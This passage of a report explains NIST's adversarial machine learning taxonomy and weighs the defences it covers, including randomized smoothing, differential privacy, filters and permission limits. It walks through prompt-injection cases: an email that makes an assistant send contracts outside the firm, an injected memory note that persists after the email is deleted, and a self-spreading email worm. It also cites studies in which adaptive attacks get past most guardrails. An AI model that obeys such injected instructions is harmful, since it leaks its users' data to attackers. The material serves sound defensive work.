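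- If the employee had every right to open the files and the assistant had no rule against sending them, it worked as designed. The employee may still have stolen the contracts, but the firm should treat that as an ordinary insider theft.

The case is harder to classify if the employee innocently copies the text from a web page that promises a useful prompt. The employee entered the text, but the attacker is the person who wrote the page. Vassilev and colleagues define direct prompting attacks as those in which the attacker is the main user, so indirect prompt injection fits better.

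### How the taxonomy changed between editions

An analyst using the 2024 edition would have classified some of these attacks differently. SecurityWeek summarised that edition as covering evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. Vassilev and colleagues placed their section on "abuse violations" within the part on indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition changed the term to "misuse" and moved the discussion of its techniques to direct prompting, where the user is the attacker. Anyone updating an old incident list should therefore reread each "abuse" entry before changing the label. "Abuse" is still a keyword in the 2025 edition and on NIST's page for the 2026 draft.

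The supply-chain section grew from about one page in the 2024 version to about two in the 2025 version. The 2024 section opened with deserialization vulnerabilities, which are flaws in how software loads saved files, including models. The 2025 version instead gives separate sections to data poisoning and model poisoning. It is also the first version with a section on agents, though that section takes up only about half a page. It warns that an attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code on the system where the agent works or steal data from it, and it describes research on agent security as in its early stages.

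NIST added an index in 2025, so a tester can write "NISTAML.039" in a report and a customer can look up what it means. However, availability attacks through indirect injection (.016) and time-consuming background tasks (.017) have numbers in the body of the text but are missing from the index at the front.

The 2026 draft covers agents in more detail, with a separate index that NIST calls the "Agentic SI Attacks Taxonomy". NIST did not list the entries in its announcement or say whether the 2025 numbers will stay the same, so citations should give the edition as well as the number.

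The draft's change from "AI" to "SI" (super intelligence) almost certainly comes from the White House. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported on 30 September that President Trump had signed an order for the change and given his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST released the draft less than six weeks later. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still write "AI", so anyone comparing government documents should search for both terms.

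### Where the scheme strains

One technique can serve several objectives. In the 2025 index, indirect prompt injection (.015) is listed under availability, integrity and privacy, and direct prompting (.018) is listed under those three and misuse. A reader can't tell from the number alone what the attacker wanted, so an incident record should state the objective next to it. The taxonomy's diagram of generative attacks also connects indirect prompt injection with misuse, although the index does not.

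Some attacks have no obvious place in the three groups. Someone who downloads a public model can fine-tune it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention and count it as misuse through control of the model. But it has no index number, and it fits poorly as a supply-chain attack if only the person who altered the model uses it.

An attack on an agent can continue after the malicious input is gone. Suppose the engineering firm's assistant keeps notes between sessions, and the hostile email contains an instruction to note that all contracts should go to the outside address. A week after the firm deletes the email, the employee asks the assistant to file a new contract, and it reads its note and sends the contract to that address. This is still indirect prompt injection, because nobody changed the model or its training data, but it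 persists like poisoning, so the firm has to find and delete the note as well. If the firm also fine-tunes the assistant on records of past sessions, the attack could become data poisoning without any further action by the attacker.

An attack can also spread between systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that tells an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, which spreads the malicious prompt like a computer worm. Each infection is an indirect prompt injection, but the second victim receives the message from the first, who did not write it and may not know it exists. Investigators who record only the sender will blame the wrong person, and recording the whole outbreak as one entry will lose the route the attack took. It is better to make an entry for each assistant, with its own objective and the source of the instructions, and to link the entries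 in order.

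## How to choose a defence and judge how far to trust it

One sentence in NIST's announcement of the 2024 edition made news: "No foolproof method exists as yet for protecting AI from misdirection". A reader could take this to mean that nobody has found a foolproof defence, that nobody ever will, or that the available defences are not worth using.

NIST means that nobody has found a complete defence, and Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reported a similar caution in the 2025 edition. It is harder to say whether one is possible. Researchers have proved that some kinds of defence cannot be complete, and Vassilev has since argued for a more general limit. But the report does not support the view that defences are useless. Vassilev and colleagues describe dozens, a few of which come with mathematical guarantees.

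### Matching the defence to the attack

A defence against one class of attack may do nothing against another, so an organisation should decide which attacks it is worried about before choosing a defence.

| Defence | Attacks it addresses | What it guarantees | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Nothing formal | Slower training, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Randomized smoothing | Evasion | The same answer for any change up to a calculated size | Many model runs per input, lower accuracy |
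| Formal verification | Evasion | Proof that no change within a set limit alters the answer | Very heavy computation, impractical for large models |
| Data checks | Poisoning | Usually nothing formal | Computation, loss of some good data |
| Voting among models trained on separate data | Poisoning | The same answer for up to a calculated number of poisoned records | Many models, each with less data |
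| Differential privacy | Membership inference, data reconstruction | A limit on what anyone can learn about one record | Lower accuracy |
| Safety training and filters | Direct prompting, indirect prompt injection | Nothing formal | False alarms, delay, refusals of harmless requests |
| Limited permissions | Harm from any hijacked or poisoned model | The model cannot take actions that the surrounding software blocks | A less useful system |

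### Evasion

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the correct answers for the altered inputs. With f, x, d, y and e as in the earlier account of evasion, they look for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + d), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every feature i.

L measures the model's error, and "max" stands for a search for the most damaging change. If this search takes ten steps, each training update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. In the earlier example of a linear fraud detector, the worst change always took 0.5 off a fraud's score. Adversarial training would push the scores of frauds above 0.5, or shrink the detector's weights so that an attacker could not move the score as far. With a neural network, the search may miss the worst change, so the developer has no guarantee that the model can resist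 it. The training also prepares the model only for the kinds of change that the developer searched for.

Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee. The operator adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy, and takes the majority answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of σ, and the winning answer gets a share p of the vote. Then no change smaller than

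R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For a 90% vote it is about 1.28, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula works because moving the input by a distance r also moves every noisy copy by r. In the worst case, this brings the vote r/σ standard deviations closer to an even split. A 90% vote starts 1.28 standard deviations away, so the attacker has to move the input by at least 1.28 × σ.

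Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on the fraud detector moved 100 features by 0.05 each, a distance of 0.5. That is inside the radius, so the attack would fail against any payment with this certificate. The same attack on 10,000 features would move the input a distance of 5, and the certificate would not apply. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Operators estimate the vote from a sample of noisy copies, so there is also a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

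### Poisoning

Ordinary security measures are a large part of the defence against poisoning. A developer can restrict who may change the training data and keep records of where it came from. For data from the web, the publisher can release a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer who recomputes the hash will notice if the new owner of an expired domain has replaced the content. The hash doesn't help if the file was already malicious when the publisher hashed it.

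Developers can also look for harmful records statistically. One method trains a model with and without a record and discards the record if including it lowers accuracy. This method suits attacks that reduce overall accuracy. It would probably have missed the poisoning in the invented bank case, because the small purchases looked honest and did not affect how well the model detected fraud at other shops. Vassilev and colleagues report that data checks against backdoors work best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. They call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

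Other tools inspect a finished model for backdoors or try to reconstruct the trigger. If they find a backdoor, the developer can retrain the model or remove parts of the network. Most of these tools were designed for fixed triggers in image classifiers, such as a patch in one corner of the image, and may fail against triggers that vary with the input.

Voting can provide a guarantee here too. Suppose a bank divides its data into 100 separate parts and trains a model on each. An added record goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 models classify a payment as fraudulent and 30 as genuine, 19 poisoned records cannot change the result, because the vote would still be 51 to 49 at worst. But the criminals in the bank case made hundreds of purchases, far more than 19. Each model would also have been trained on only 1% of the data.

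### Privacy attacks

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation, such as a trained model. Let M be the training process, D a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed, and S any set of possible results. The process is differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger protection, and the slack term δ allows a small probability of more leakage. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each record's influence on a training update and then adding noise.

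The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to guess that a certain person's record was in the training set. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the attacker is at most exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely to make that guess if the record was there as if it was not. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can therefore correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members, or on average about 27 in 1,000.

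Organisations often use much larger values of ε to preserve accuracy. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which makes exp(ε) about 330 million. With a bound that large, the formula alone allows a near-perfect membership test. Actual leakage may be far lower, because the formula covers the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend auditing as well, for example by planting made-up records in the training data and measuring how well an attacker can detect them.

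Differential privacy also offers some protection against poisoning, but the protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. With ε = 1, five poisoned records can make a result up to exp(5) (about 148) times as likely. Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, and studies testing it against property inference have reported negative results. Operators can make extraction harder by limiting queries, although a well-resourced attacker may get around the limit.

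### Generative systems and agents

Developers can train a generative model to refuse harmful requests, or to give the system prompt priority over instructions in a document. They can also add a filter, often a second model, that checks the model's inputs or outputs. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

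Filters vary a lot in quality. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares small filters. Four of them missed 5% to 13% of harmful requests in plain form and 13% to 24% of altered ones. They typically took 14 to 72 milliseconds per check. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) reports that adding retrieved documents changed the verdicts of input filters in 10.9% of cases on average. Most of these changes made a filter miss something it had caught without the documents.

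Large models can do better. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), the best filter caught 97.7% of what it should have flagged in records of agents' actions and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the rest. Even at those rates, if 100 out of a million actions were attacks, the filter would catch about 98 of them and raise about 12,000 false alarms. Staff who had to review them all might soon approve them without looking.

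Limits on an assistant's permissions hold even when an attacker has fooled the model, provided that ordinary software enforces them. The engineering firm whose assistant sent out its contracts could require an employee to approve every attachment that goes to an outside address. It could also have a separate model, with no access to files, read incoming mail and pass on only fixed details such as the sender and delivery date. A hijacked assistant could still give a false summary, and the limits make the assistant less convenient.

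Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people or untrusted material may produce malicious output. For an agent that handles anything valuable, the best first defence is therefore to limit its permissions. Filters and safety training can then reduce how often anyone tests those limits.

### Why good test results can mislead

Some of the report's reasons for caution are theoretical. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Safety training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore leaves the model vulnerable to such prompts. They also cite a result showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly.

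Making a model more robust can also lower its accuracy and make it less fair. Suppose one fraud detector is right on 95% of ordinary payments and 60% of altered ones, a second on 93% and 60%, and a third on 90% and 75%. A bank can reject the second, because the first is better on ordinary payments and equally good on altered ones. Choosing between the first and third depends on how often the bank expects attacks and how much they would cost.

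The most practical problem is that developers often test a defence against old attacks, whereas a real attacker can adapt to it. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on simulated office tasks in which some of the data it read contained hostile instructions. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, developed new attacks for the test, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. Repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers.

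Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did something similar with 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They gave attackers plenty of computing power and let them adjust their attacks in response to each defence. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and adaptive attacks now succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

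- Two defences that used special prompts had allowed as few as 1% of standard attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- For one defence that trained the model to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four filters failed against more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth against 71%.

On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants between them succeeded in all of them. This is strong evidence that tests with a fixed list of attacks are a poor measure of safety against a determined person. But Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how much effort each attack took, so their results do not show which defence would be hardest for an attacker to break.

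Newer models look more resistant, at least per attempt. Dziemian (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models without the user noticing. They succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. These figures are not comparable with CAISI's because the tasks and attackers were different. Repeated attempts also make a successful attack more likely. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, someone who made 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

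A buyer should ask a vendor who attacked the product, whether they knew how it worked, and how many attempts they had. A success rate is of little use if the attackers got only one try and used attacks from an old list.

### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published the proof in May, and an earlier version appeared in 2025. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The proof follows a later version of the theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

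Vassilev first assumes that prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. A policy determines which prompts the system should block. A "checker" is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. The argument then goes as follows:

1. There are infinitely many prompts to block, because an attacker can always make a harmful prompt longer by adding harmless text.
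2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many of the prompts to block.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm this statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through every such prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that prompt.
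4. This search program needs only some fixed code and the number n, which is short to write down. One million, for example, takes 20 binary digits. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that only programs longer than n can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

The argument shows that there are true statements about prompts that a given checker cannot confirm. This does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. The statement in the proof concerns how long a program must be to output a prompt, whereas a filter has to determine whether the prompt is harmful, and the proof does not connect the two. A filter that blocked every prompt would let no attack through, even though the theorem would also apply to it. Such a filter would be useless, so a proof about practical guardrails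 would have to include the requirement that they let legitimate requests through.

Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle, though nobody could compile it in practice.

The attack studies are better evidence that current guardrails have gaps. Even if Vassilev's conclusion is correct, the proof doesn't show how much time or money an attacker would need to find a gap, and Vassilev points out that it provides no method for finding one. The guarantees of certified defences such as randomized smoothing and differential privacy also still hold within their stated bounds, because neither involves recognising every harmful prompt.

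In NIST's announcement, Vassilev recommends that organisations keep red teams searching for new attacks, update their guardrails with what the teams find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make an attack take more resources than attackers have. The advice is sensible even if the proof establishes less than NIST says.

### Selling defences while warning about them

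In NIST's 2024 announcement, Vassilev said that anyone who claims to have solved the theoretical problems of securing AI is selling "snake oil". Fordyce and Anderson worked for Robust Intelligence, which sold an AI Firewall, so it may seem odd that they co-wrote a warning about that kind of product.

The warning is consistent with the company's business unless the company promises complete protection. A product that stops many attacks can be worth its price, and Vassilev also defends the value of "partial security". Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

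A commercial interest could still have affected the report in less obvious ways. Its message that AI systems need constant attention suits a company that sells continuing protection. But the report is quite critical of filters, and its main warnings rest on published research that anyone can check. There is no good evidence that the interest distorted its conclusions. Buyers should expect the same proof from a vendor whose staff helped write the report as from any other vendor.

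### What the report asks of risk managers

Vassilev and colleagues ask risk managers not to rely on testing alone. Testing before release can close off many attacks and make the rest too much work for some attackers, but the results can become outdated when someone invents a new attack or the developer changes the model. They therefore suggest continuing to test after deployment, monitoring how people use the system, and combining these measures with ordinary cybersecurity.

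They also want organisations to consider measures beyond testing before they trust a model with high-stakes decisions. For an agent, that mainly means limiting its permissions, even if its filter has caught every attack so far.
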